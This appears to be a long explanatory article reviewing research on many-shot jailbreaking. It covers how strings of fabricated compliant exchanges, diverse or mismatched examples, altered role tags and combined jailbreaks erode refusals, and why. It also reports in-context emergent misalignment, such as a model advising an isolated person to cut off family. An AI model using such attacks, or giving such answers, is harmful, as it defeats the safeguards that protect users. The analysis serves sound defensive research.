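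But the researchers used only the yes-or-no psychopathy questions for this comparison. They didn't report how often GPT-4 would plan a disinformation campaign after 205 examples, or how often Llama 2 would explain how to obtain illegal goods. The paper's separate test on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, also used Claude 2.0. The 2024 evidence that many-shot prompts can extract harmful instructions therefore comes from that one model.

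Anthropic's post describes the technique as effective on its own models and those of other AI companies, which is accurate if "effective" means that the examples change the model's behaviour. Even combined, the two sets of results don't show that GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 73% of deceptive requests, or to any particular share of them.

Besides the success rate, the comparison uses the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers. For each question, the researchers recorded the probability that the model assigned to the harmful answer, given the examples before it. They took the logarithm of this probability, reversed its sign and averaged the result over many questions. Lower values mean the attack is closer to working. With natural logarithms, a harmful answer with a 10% chance scores 2.3, one with a 50% chance scores 0.7, and one with a 99% chance scores 0.01.

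This measure can detect progress before any harmful answers appear. If eight more examples raise the chance of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a sample of 256 answers will almost certainly contain no harmful ones either time, but the negative log-likelihood will fall from 13.8 to 9.2. The researchers also used the measure to fit a curve to the growth in the attack's effectiveness.

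The score is easiest to interpret when the answer is a single word, as in the personality test. For a long answer, it gives the probability of one exact text, although the model could comply in many other wordings. A long harmful answer can therefore score very poorly even when the model complies with most requests.

Google's models are missing because Google didn't provide the log-probabilities this measure requires. The researchers could still have counted yes and no answers from them, as they did for the other five models. The omission is unfortunate because Google's models had the longest context windows of the period, and so the most room for examples.

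### How precise are the percentages?

Anil and colleagues answered "no" to the question about error bars and statistical significance on the methods checklist that NeurIPS requires. They argued that the effects are qualitative and that trends describe them better than precise numbers do. With a fixed computing budget, they preferred showing the same pattern on several datasets to measuring one dataset very precisely.

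The table has no error bars, but readers can estimate them. Although the paper gives a sample of 512 requests per category, every percentage in the table is a whole multiple of 1/256, so the rates probably come from 256 requests. With a sample of that size, a rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points. The rise from under 1% to 73% is far larger than that, but the five-point gap between deception and discrimination at 205 shots could be due to chance.

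The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because the prompts overlapped. In the published procedure, the researchers made each new prompt by moving one pair further along a shuffled list of question-and-answer pairs, so neighbouring prompts shared nearly all their examples. At 205 shots, 256 such prompts would use only about 460 different pairs out of the 2,500 in a category. If those pairs were by chance unusually persuasive, every prompt in the category would tend to work better. Luck of this kind could shift an individual percentage, but it can't explain the overall result, because the same rise appeared in all four categories and in two other tests with different material.

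Outsiders can't easily check these figures. Anil and colleagues acknowledge in the checklist that they ran the experiments on proprietary code, data and models, and every success rate in the table depends on that proprietary material. They didn't release the malicious requests or the invented answers, though there are good reasons to keep a collection of harmful answers private. Other researchers could most easily repeat the psychopathy test on Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, since the questions and models are public.

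### Did the model give useful answers?

The grader for malicious requests checked whether Claude 2.0 had complied, not whether its answers were correct, so instructions that would never work could still count as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues note that most jailbreak research equates refusal with safety, an assumption that other researchers increasingly question.

Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of grader can matter. They tested eight jailbreaks, including one that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, on three open models. A simple grader that counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success gave the translation attack a 96% success rate. The grader that assessed whether answers were specific and convincing gave it 2.7%. Of 50 answers the researchers read, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

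On Vicuna 7B, another small open model, an in-context attack with 20 examples had a success rate of 40% with the phrase-matching grader, 4% with a trained classifier and 44% with the grader that checked for specific, convincing answers.

The grader in the 2024 study was better than searching for refusal phrases, because it judged whether an answer was potentially harmful and researchers had compared its judgments with human labels. It probably would have counted a detailed but wrong answer as a successful jailbreak, though probably not an answer that only repeated the question.

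In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the correctness of jailbroken answers without having to judge dangerous instructions. They made models refuse questions on harmless subjects with known answers, such as school mathematics, then used jailbreaks to get answers anyway. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken. If a model usually solves 90% of the problems but gets 45% of its jailbroken answers right, the tax is 50%.

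Many-shot prompts with 50 to 200 examples largely preserved the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on both mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions about biosecurity. A method called PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request until the target answers, reduced accuracy on the mathematics problems by up to 91%. Methods that substantially alter the request tended to reduce accuracy the most. Many-shot prompts may preserve it better because they can leave the attacker's final question unchanged.

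This makes it more likely that the harmful answers in the 2024 study were about as good as Claude 2.0 could give. The evidence is indirect because Nikolić and colleagues tested different models on short problems with checkable answers. Their many-shot prompts got past the refusals on fewer than 20% of the biosecurity questions. The tax is measured only on questions the model answered, which may have been easier than the rest.

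Even a jailbreak with a low tax can produce mistakes. In one case, a model correctly solved a word problem about two workers' cargo earnings but refused when the researchers changed the cargo to contraband. After 100 examples, it answered in detail but got the arithmetic wrong, calculating a difference of 7 kilograms instead of 20. A grader that checked only for compliance would have marked that answer as a success.

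## How closely must the examples match the final request?

In the 2024 tests, the attack worked even when the examples covered different subjects from the final request, as long as they included several kinds of harm. Examples from a single unrelated category failed in the one case tested. The wording of the role tags mattered little.

How closely the examples must match the request matters most for an attacker who lacks the dangerous knowledge needed to write matching ones. If examples on other subjects work too, that attacker can write them on familiar subjects and still get the model to supply the missing knowledge.

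### Examples from other subjects

Anil and colleagues tested mismatched examples on Claude 2.0, using deceptive requests as the final requests. One set of prompts used examples only from the discrimination category, and another used examples from every category except deception. The discrimination examples failed, but the mixed examples worked about as well as examples of deception.

Suppose developers have trained a model to refuse questions about gardening, cooking, plumbing and car repair. If a prompt contains 200 exchanges in which an assistant answers cooking questions, the model might still refuse to discuss roses, because it has only seen the assistant talk about cooking. If the exchanges also cover plumbing and car repair, the model has seen an assistant that answers questions on many topics, so it is more likely to answer one about roses.

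The researchers then repeated the mixed test with each of their four categories as the target. The results were weaker than for deception alone, the case they chose for the main text. Leaving out the target category lowered the success rate in most cases, although the rate still rose steadily with the number of examples.

There is even less evidence that narrow examples fail. With four categories, there are twelve ways to pair examples from one category with a final request from another, and the researchers report results for only one. They write that the pattern applies to most categories, but their additional results cover only mixed examples.

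That one pairing changed the form of the answers as well as the variety of subjects. The paper's sample answer for discrimination is a short essay defending a prejudice, while its sample answer for deception is a numbered plan. A prompt with 200 such essays contains no examples of an assistant giving instructions. Examples about illegal goods, where the sample answer is also a numbered plan, might have worked on deceptive requests despite covering a single category. The test can't show whether the discrimination examples failed because they were too narrow or because they contained the wrong kind of answer.

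A separate group within the team tested the attack on HarmBench with their own code and also found that diverse examples helped, which gives some support for the role of variety. However, they again used Claude 2.0. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent advantage for mixed topics on other models.

### Could one set of examples work for every request?

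Anil and colleagues suggest that a long enough prompt with diverse enough examples could become a "universal" jailbreak. An attacker could then put the same examples in front of a harmful request on any subject.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) made a similar claim about the few-shot version of the attack in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. They list universality among its advantages because an attacker can write the examples once and reuse them. They randomly chose 20 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of about 500, and paired them with harmful answers. GPT-4 complied with 81% of AdvBench requests when these examples were in the prompt, and with none when they weren't. This shows that examples don't have to be tailored to each request. But the examples came from the same collection as the requests, so many of the subjects may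 have overlapped.

The 2024 results are a better test of unfamiliar subjects because the researchers deliberately left the target category out of the examples. Success still rose steadily with more examples. This is the best evidence for a universal jailbreak, because it suggests that extra examples can make up for a poor match. No one knows how many extra examples an attacker would need, and for a well-protected subject the number might exceed what fits in the context window.

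The results also don't cover the case that motivated the test, an attacker seeking help with a biological weapon. The researchers left out broad categories, such as violence or deception, rather than a specialised field in which few people could write the examples. Developers may also train their models more heavily to refuse requests in such a field.

Even if the model complied, someone who knows too little to write the examples would struggle to spot mistakes in the answer. The data suggest that varied examples could partly make up for a lack of relevant ones on Claude 2.0, but not that this holds universally.

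### Changing the role tags

A provider might try to detect the attack by looking for prompts that repeat the user and assistant tags hundreds of times. To see whether an attacker could avoid this, Anil and colleagues tried translating the tags into another language, replacing them with "Question" and "Answer", and swapping them so that the user's words appeared under the assistant's tag and vice versa.

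The researchers measured the effect with the negative log-likelihood of insulting replies. On logarithmic axes, this score falls in a nearly straight line as the number of examples grows. The line's height, or intercept, shows how strongly the model resists at the start. Its slope, or exponent, shows how quickly further examples reduce that resistance.

Changing the tags shifted the height of the line substantially but barely changed its slope, so an attacker who had to avoid the standard tags could still succeed with a long enough prompt. The changes even seemed to make the attack more effective. The researchers suggest this may be because the altered prompts looked less like the conversations used in safety training.

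They report these variations only for insults, which Claude 2.0 produced after far fewer examples than it needed to comply with malicious requests. Changing the tags might have a different effect on requests that the model resists more strongly.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) examines a related case, in which the provider removes genuine role tags from user input and the attacker uses invented ones instead. The attack worked about equally well whether the invented tags stayed the same throughout the prompt or kept changing.

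### How a model learns new tags

Anil and colleagues also examined a model's activations to see how it handles unfamiliar tags. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a model uses to represent each token as it processes text. Researchers can treat each list as a direction in space and compare it with others.

The researchers first recorded the activations at the genuine user and assistant tags in 1,000 conversations. They averaged the difference between the two to get a direction that points from "user" to "assistant". In 100 other conversations, they then replaced the tags with unrelated words ("banana" for the user and "orange" for the assistant) or with the names Bob and Helen.

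Each time one of these words appeared as a tag, they calculated the cosine similarity between its activations and the user-to-assistant direction. This measure is 1 when two directions are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Within the first few exchanges, the activations for "orange" came to point towards the assistant and those for "banana" towards the user. The activations for the genuine tags changed little over the conversation, as one would expect if the model had already learned them.

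In another test, the researchers deleted the user's first message, so the conversation opened with the assistant. The model at first reversed the two roles, presumably because a user normally speaks first. It corrected them as the conversation continued, so it must have used something besides the speaking order, such as what each speaker said.

If a model can learn new tags from a few exchanges, a prompt with hundreds of examples gives it more than enough, which fits the finding that altered tags didn't slow the attack. But the researchers didn't interfere with the new representations to see whether the attack then failed, so the analysis doesn't prove that altered prompts work because the model learns the tags. Ye and colleagues later found that models rely more on writing style than on tags, which would also explain why tags that keep changing work about as well as consistent ones.

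### Adding another jailbreak

Anil and colleagues also combined the many-shot prompt with two existing jailbreaks. One exploits the conflict between a model's training to be helpful and its training to be safe. Adding it made harmful answers more likely at every prompt length tested, so an attacker would need fewer examples to reach a given success rate.

The other adds a string of characters that a computer optimised to weaken refusals. It had a large effect when the prompt contained no examples but a much smaller one in longer prompts. The researchers suspected that the string's effect depended on its position in the text. An attacker therefore can't assume that the effects of two jailbreaks that work separately will add up.

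### When narrow examples have broad effects

Research on emergent misalignment seems at first to contradict the failure of the discrimination examples. In emergent misalignment, a model learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers discovered it by fine-tuning models on code with security flaws. In 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported that examples in a prompt could produce it too.

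Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, measured how often this happens. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of an assistant recommending either risky investments or reckless extreme sports, then asked one of 64 questions, mostly on other subjects. A second model scored each answer. The rate of coherent but clearly misaligned answers was 31% after the financial examples and 32% after the sports examples.

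Some of the questions involved money or physical danger, so the researchers also analysed 35 that involved neither. The rates hardly changed, at 29% and 31%. In one case, a person who felt isolated after moving abroad was advised to cut off all contact with friends and family at home.

More examples didn't strengthen the effect. Liu and colleagues varied the number in a separate test, which also included examples of an assistant stating false beliefs:

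| Examples in the prompt | Misaligned after financial examples (%) | Misaligned after false beliefs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.6 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 39.7 | 16.1 |
| 8 | 39.7 | 14.3 |
| 16 | 27.4 | 17.2 |
| 32 | 9.4 | 15.6 |
| 64 | 7.8 | 12.7 |

Refusals became more common as the financial prompts grew longer, the opposite of what happened in many-shot jailbreaking. But the researchers used only one set of examples in this test, so they couldn't tell whether the increase came from the number of examples, their content or the length of the prompt.

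The effect also varied between models. xAI's Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 11% of the time after eight financial examples and 12.5% after eight false beliefs. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached 6% after false beliefs and under 2% after financial advice. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers, but with only 32 answers per condition, a true rate of a few per cent could easily have gone unnoticed. Several open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent effect, even when the researchers gave some of them 128 examples.

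A similar study of harmless examples had mixed results. In *weird generalisation*, narrow training changes a model's behaviour broadly. For instance, training on a few facts about a historical figure can lead a model to adopt that person's character. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that examples in a prompt can cause such changes, but the method failed with three of the original datasets, which covered German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names.

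### The same answers in a different form

Liu and colleagues found that how they presented the examples mattered far more than the labels on them. When they gave Gemini the same harmful answers as document extracts, fewer than 1% of its replies were misaligned. Labelling the question-and-answer pairs as bad examples also removed the effect. But when they told the model to continue in the style of the documents, the rate rose to 68%. The same instruction produced no misaligned answers when the documents were safe.

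The layout of the examples made much less difference. The researchers wrote them in four formats, including plain transcripts and two formats that programmers use for data. On a new set of 35 questions, chosen to bring out bad traits, the rates ranged from 53% to 68%. This agrees with the 2024 tag tests, in which every variation still gave the model a series of answers to continue.

Genuine assistant turns had little effect by themselves. When the harmful answers were in a real conversation history, Gemini's rate on the same 35 questions was 5% after financial advice and 1% after sports advice. Adding an instruction to continue the pattern raised these rates to 52% and 46%. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the comparison with the four written formats is rough. Still, the result fits Anil and colleagues' suggestion that safety training may protect a model better in the standard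 format than in an unfamiliar one.

Grok was more sensitive to the source of the answers. With the instruction to continue, its rate was 35% when the financial advice appeared in assistant turns but only 1% when it appeared as the output of a software tool. Gemini followed the answers from both sources. Role tags may therefore matter more in attacks on some models than on others.

### Why did narrow examples fail in 2024?

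Claude 2.0 had to comply with deceptive requests that it would normally refuse, while Gemini only had to give bad answers to mostly harmless questions that it would have answered anyway. Gemini's task was probably easier, so eight examples of reckless advice could change a model's general attitude without overcoming its refusals.

The choice of model may matter as much. Claude Opus 4.8 showed no emergent misalignment in the 2026 tests, so narrow examples failed on the Anthropic models in both studies. Anil and colleagues might have seen a different result if they had tested discrimination examples on a more susceptible model.

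Narrow examples may also affect only requests that resemble them in some way. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in models they had fine-tuned on narrow harmful data. They measured how close each test question was to the training data in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to closer questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Form mattered as well as subject, since rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, reduced misalignment by about half on average.

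By that account, essays on discrimination may have been too far from plans for deception, while a mixed prompt was more likely to include something close. But Li and colleagues studied fine-tuning, and they found no such effect when they prompted a model to adopt an evil persona. Gemini's nearly unchanged rate on unrelated questions also casts doubt on the account, although questions on different subjects can still be similar in form if they all ask for advice.

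A direct test would give one model the same narrow examples before questions it normally refuses and before questions it normally answers. Neither Anil and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report such a comparison.

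## Why do examples in a prompt override safety training?

Anil and colleagues hypothesize that many-shot jailbreaking works through ordinary in-context learning. With enough examples, the pattern in the prompt outweighs the model's safety training. Their main evidence is that the formula for how the attack strengthens with more examples also fits in-context learning on harmless tasks.

Other researchers have offered more detailed explanations. One is that the model uses the examples to infer what kind of speaker produced the text it is continuing. Another is that the examples act like a brief round of fine-tuning whose effects last only while the prompt is in context.

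### The power law

The formula gives the average negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer after n examples:

negative log-likelihood = C·n^(−α) + K

C and α (alpha) correspond to the intercept and exponent in the role-tag tests. If K is zero, the score after one example equals C, so a large C means that the model starts out very unlikely to give the harmful answer. A larger α makes the score fall faster as n grows. The score approaches K but never falls below it, however long the prompt. On logarithmic axes, a positive K makes the otherwise straight line flatten out.

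Suppose the harmful answer is a single word, with C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0. After 64 examples the score is 8 divided by the square root of 64, which is 1. With natural logarithms, a score of 1 means a probability of 37%. The table gives the probability for these invented values and for two variations:

| Examples | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C = 16, α = 0.5 | C = 8, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
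| 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.35% |
| 16 | 14% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 5.9% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 24% |

Doubling C quadruples the number of examples an attacker needs, so reaching a probability of 37% takes 256 examples instead of 64. Halving α instead would raise the number needed for the same probability to 4,096. Raising K could defeat the attack at any prompt length. With K = 5, the probability could never exceed 0.7%.

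These percentages give the chance of one exact answer, not the attack success rate. On the malicious requests, Claude 2.0's average scores were roughly 400 to 560 for prompts of up to 64 examples. A score of 400 means the chance of that exact text is less than one in 10^170. Yet with 64 examples, the model complied with 14% to 37% of these requests, depending on the category.

The formula also doesn't show why the score falls on long answers. The model may be growing more willing to comply, or it may only be picking up the style of the examples, such as their numbered steps, which makes each word of the harmful answer easier to predict.

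### The same curve on harmless tasks

The six harmless tests were LogiQA (logical reasoning), TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), CREAK (judging claims about well-known people and things) and CommonsenseQA. Anil and colleagues ran them on Claude 2.0's base model, the version before Anthropic trained it as an assistant. A base model has had no training in refusing, so the power law can't come only from wearing down refusals.

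The attack curves had similar slopes in all four categories of malicious request, even though an essay defending a prejudice has little in common with instructions for smuggling. We would expect this if a general learning process caused the effect. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* also reports a power law for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, so the pattern isn't specific to Anthropic's models.

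But two processes can follow the same curve without sharing a cause. For example, the temperature of a cup of tea and the amount of many medicines in the blood fall along curves of the same shape. So Anil and colleagues describe the match as "some evidence" that the mechanisms are related.

Other formulas fit about as well as the power law. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared four formulas on seven models from Meta and Google, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They used reasoning problems, personality questions and harmful requests. The average errors ranged only from 16.0% to 16.8% of the mean probability, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant. When several formulas fit about equally well, the fact that one of them fits is weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

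### Do larger models learn the pattern faster?

Anil and colleagues attacked Claude 2.0 models of several sizes, all trained with reinforcement learning. The larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given score. They also had larger exponents, so the score fell faster as the prompt grew. This fits the hypothesis, because larger models are often better at learning harmless tasks from examples too. The result worried the researchers because it suggests that developers could make the problem worse just by building bigger models.

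The paper's appendix complicates that conclusion. In it, the researchers tried a more elaborate formula on an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters. The plain power law breaks down when a prompt contains no examples, because the score becomes infinite. The new formula replaces n with 1 + n/n_c, where n_c is a constant fitted to the data, so the curve levels off for very short prompts. It also adds a term that depends only on the model's size.

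This formula fitted TruthfulQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the same exponent for every size of model. On those tasks, larger models started from a better score but didn't learn faster from the examples. The formula has six adjustable numbers, which makes it easier to fit the data. It also didn't fit the psychopathy questions, the only one of the three tests that involves bad behaviour.

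Larger models seem to need fewer examples, either because they learn faster or because they start closer to the answer, depending on the task. The results compare models within a family, where developers used similar training, so they can't be used to predict whether a large, recent model will be more vulnerable than a small, old one with different safety training.

### A toy model of attention

Anil and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to see how a power law might arise. Its early layers summarise each example at the example's last token. A single attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier in the text, then averages these summaries with equal weight, and the later layers use the average to answer the final question. The average is slightly off by chance, as a poll differs from an election result, and the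 typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, n. To a first approximation, errors in opposite directions cancel out, and the expected success rate's remaining distance from its limit is proportional to 1/n. This is a power law with an exponent of −1, or α = 1 in the formula.

The result is only suggestive. The toy model gives one exponent for everything, while the measured exponents vary with the task and, in the Claude 2.0 family, with model size. Depending on how the later layers behave, the toy model also allows the success rate to fall toward its limit, so that more examples make harmful answers less likely. The researchers based the three stages on studies of prompts with about ten examples and left it to others to check whether real models process hundreds of examples this way.

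### Which speaker is the model continuing?

A language model's original training text comes from many kinds of writers, from patient teachers to people who insult strangers. To predict the next word well, the model has to infer from the text so far what kind of writer produced it. On this view, safety training makes a harmful writer improbable but not impossible, and the examples in a many-shot prompt are evidence that the text comes from one.

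Bayes' theorem describes how a perfectly rational observer would weigh that evidence. The observer starts with a prior, the probability of a hypothesis before any evidence, and adjusts it according to how well the hypothesis predicts each new observation. Suppose the model that won't discuss gardening starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 that the assistant in a transcript will discuss it. If such an assistant is twice as likely to give each gardening answer as one that avoids the topic, every example doubles the odds. The probability is only 9% after ten examples but 99% after twenty.

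Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, developed a theory of this kind a year before Anthropic published the attack. They treated a model as a weighted mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component. They proved that if the two are different enough, some prompt will bring out the bad behaviour, however small the ill-behaved component's weight. The prompt length they proved sufficient grows only with the logarithm of one divided by that weight. In the gardening example, if the permissive assistant were a thousand times less likely at the start, the attacker would need just ten more examples.

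Another of their theorems helps explain why it matters who writes the assistant's side. In a genuine conversation, each well-behaved reply adds evidence for the well-behaved component, so the attacker has to supply more text to overcome it. A many-shot attacker writes the replies as well as the questions, so none of the replies add that evidence.

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B, a chat model from Meta. Nobody knows how to extract an ill-behaved component from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to express disagreeable attitudes and used it as a stand-in. They then gave the original model sentences that the copy had written. From the first few measurements, they estimated that about three sentences would make the original model disagreeable too, and its behavior changed at roughly that length. The test supports the theory's prediction of how the behavior changes,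 but not the claim that the original model contained such a component. It is also much easier to get a model to express a disagreeable attitude than to give dangerous instructions.

Arora and colleagues compared four formulas, one of which comes directly from Bayes' theorem. Its adjustable numbers include the prior for each task, the probability of an example under each task, and how much the model learns per example. To check them, the researchers trained small models from scratch on artificial text drawn equally from five sources. The fitted priors came out roughly equal, as expected. When they fitted each formula to only the first 5% of the curve, the Bayesian one predicted the rest best, with an average error of about 5%, compared with 6% for the power law.

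On real models, the Bayesian formula had no clear advantage over the others, though it gave a plausible account of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers compared the base model with the version Meta had trained to follow instructions. The trained version had a lower prior for harmful behaviour, but a long enough run of examples still made that behaviour dominant. Arora and colleagues conclude that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't claim to have proved that language models work this way.

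### Predicting the tipping point

A stronger test is to change something inside the model and see whether the theory predicts the result. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) does this with activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it processes text. A direction for psychopathy, for instance, is the average difference between activations on psychopathic and ordinary answers.

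In their theory, steering changes the prior and examples add evidence. The two simply add up in the log odds, the logarithm of the odds that the model will show the behaviour:

log odds = b + γ·n^p + a·m

Here b is the starting point, which is negative for a behaviour the model normally avoids. The term γ·n^p is the evidence from n examples, and a·m is the effect of steering with strength m. The model reaches its tipping point, a 50% chance of showing the behaviour, when the total is zero.

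With invented values of b = −8, γ = 1 and p = 0.5, that happens after 64 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds would lower the number to 36, and subtracting 2 would raise it to 100. The change is also abrupt. Without steering, the probability would rise from 2% after 16 examples to 96% after 128.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the theory mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with yes-or-no questions about five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism. They fitted the formula to some steering strengths and predicted the model's answers at others. The predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.98 on average, and at 0.97 for the tipping points. This is better evidence than a good fit alone, because the researchers intervened in the model and the number of examples it needed shifted as predicted.

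The test was still narrow. The researchers used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and questions with two possible answers, whereas a model can respond to a harmful request with a refusal, a partial answer, a warning or full instructions. Steering also had no clear effect on some models, including Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. Predicting how a new steering strength will affect a known persona is easier than predicting when a model will comply with a new kind of harmful request.

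The theory also doesn't explain why later examples have less effect. For a strict Bayesian observer, the hundredth equally informative example would count as much as the first, so p would be 1. In real models the evidence builds up more slowly, and Bigelow and colleagues set p below 1 to match the power laws that earlier researchers had measured.

### Examples as temporary fine-tuning

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains the attack as a kind of training. Fine-tuning a model on harmful answers changes its weights a little with each example. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a transformer reading a prompt can behave as if its weights had changed in a similar way, although the stored weights stay the same. By this account, 100 harmful examples in a prompt act like a short round of fine-tuning on those examples.

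The researchers looked for signs of this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They recorded the activations at the end of a fixed harmful request and plotted them on a two-dimensional map made from harmful and harmless requests sent alone. With one harmful example in front of it, the request lay among the harmful ones, in the region where the models refuse. It moved steadily away from them with two, four and eight examples, and with 16 it lay among the harmless requests.

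The map shows that the request moves, but not that this movement makes the model comply. Qwen's results suggest that movement alone isn't enough. After 16 examples, the request had already crossed to the harmless side, but even with 32, Qwen gave harmful answers to fewer than half the requests in two standard collections.

The mathematical argument is weaker than some of the paper's language implies. It relies on an approximation that holds only when the examples change the model slightly, while a successful attack changes its behaviour a great deal. The main equation also divides the combined effect of the examples by their number, so 100 similar examples would move the request no further than ten, unless the size of each step grew for some other reason. The argument therefore does not derive the rise in success with longer prompts, which is the main thing to be explained. Chen and colleagues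 acknowledge that the approximation leaves out details of the models' architecture and safety training. They used the idea to design a defence that adds a single refusal to the end of the prompt.

The Bayesian and fine-tuning accounts could both be right, because the first describes what the model infers from the examples and the second describes how its internal calculations might carry out that inference. Bigelow and colleagues also expect activations to move from one direction towards another as examples accumulate, so the drift on the map doesn't favour either explanation.

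### What harmless examples reveal

If the examples merely taught a model that "the assistant always complies", harmless questions with helpful answers should weaken its refusals as much as harmful ones do. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested this on four open models by mixing the two kinds of example in different proportions and measuring how often the models complied with 1,404 harmful requests, each sent twice with different examples.

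Harmful and harmless examples weren't interchangeable in any of the models. With the number of harmful examples held constant, adding harmless ones made Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 4 31B less likely to comply. It made no significant difference to OLMo 3.1 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and made OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B very slightly more likely to comply.

The Bayesian account can explain either of the first two results after the fact, but it didn't predict them. Good and bad assistants both answer harmless questions helpfully, so such answers may carry no information about which kind is speaking, as with OLMo. Or a transcript full of everyday questions may point to an ordinary, well-behaved assistant, as Dai and Patel suggest for Llama and Gemma.

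The effect of the examples also depended on how the model had been trained. Dai and Patel found that harmless examples in the prompt did increase harmful compliance in an earlier version of OLMo, which had been trained only on written examples of good replies. The effect disappeared after the next stage of training, in which the model learned to favour the better of two answers. Only after that stage does the model seem to have distinguished between helping in general and helping with harm.

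The order of the examples also mattered. With 32 of each kind, Gemma's compliance rate was about 35 percentage points higher when the harmful examples came last than when they came first. The difference was about 19 points for Llama and 13 for OLMo, while GPT-OSS-20B stayed resistant in every order. The simple version of each theory doesn't explain this. A Bayesian observer reaches the same conclusion from the same evidence in any order, and the approximation that Chen and colleagues use adds up the effects of the examples, which also ignores order. Both would need to give recent examples more weight. Real fine-tuning can favour recent examples too, so a fuller version of that account might explain the pattern.

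### Why a harmless cure may be hard to find

If many-shot jailbreaking and useful in-context learning depend on the same internal circuits, weakening one could weaken the other. The city council that pastes in a thousand sorted letters wants the model to follow their pattern even where it differs from the model's usual behavior. An attacker wants the same thing. Making the model less responsive to long runs of examples might stop the attacker but also make the model worse at sorting the council's letters. Anil and colleagues raise this concern under the same condition, and nobody has shown that the two abilities share circuits.

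Even if the abilities do share circuits, a model could learn a pattern from a prompt and still decline to act on it. Dai and Patel found signs of this when they began every example answer with the word "Answer:". Llama copied the word in 87% of its refusals, so it had learned from the examples and refused anyway. Gemma's refusals showed almost no copying in a test where the example answers opened with a cheerful offer to help. It copied the phrase in 52% of the answers in which it complied but in only 0.1% of its refusals.

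A defence might therefore strengthen refusals without weakening the model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* offers some support for this. After targeted training, Llama 3.1 8B resisted the attack but could still learn a harmless task from examples. The task was to label each digit in a string of ones and zeros as odd or even, which is far simpler than sorting letters into 60 categories.

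## Did it work on other and later models?

Many-shot prompts have worked on several models besides Claude 2.0, but success rates vary widely. *For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026) tested 256-example prompts on five recent large models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave harmful answers to about two-thirds of the requests, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gave none. On some smaller open models, the attack stopped getting stronger after a few dozen examples.

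### A second test on Claude 2.0

The earliest check appeared in the 2024 paper itself. A separate part of the team wrote its own code and tried the attack on 200 requests from HarmBench, which cover subjects such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment and misinformation. Claude 2.0 refused every request when it was sent alone, but gave harmful answers to 31% of them when the prompt included 128 examples. The best of the jailbreaks that HarmBench's creators had already tried on the same model, PAIR, succeeded 2% of the time.

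The team didn't need a helpful-only model to write the examples, because HarmBench's creators had published the answers they collected while testing 18 models. GPT-4 was the grader. On 200,000 answers, it agreed with HarmBench's own labels 91% of the time, and in most of the disagreements HarmBench's label was "harmful" and GPT-4's was not. GPT-4 therefore labeled fewer answers harmful, so the change of grader probably doesn't explain the gap between 31% and 2%.

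Anil and colleagues call this "an unofficial attempt at replicating our findings". The code, requests, examples and grader all differed from those in the main experiments, so a programming mistake or an oddity in the private dataset is unlikely to explain both results. But the researchers belonged to the same team, knew what the main experiments had found, and attacked the same model.

The examples came from the same 200 requests that the team used as targets. A prompt with 128 different examples uses nearly two-thirds of them, so many target requests probably closely resembled an example in the prompt. On the other hand, the team warns that 31% may be too low. Categories with few requests supplied few examples and had the lowest success rates.

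The attack worked somewhat better when all the examples came from the target request's own category, especially in short prompts. This result is better evidence for using examples that match the request than for using diverse ones, although Anil and colleagues cite the HarmBench test as support for diversity.

### Five small open models

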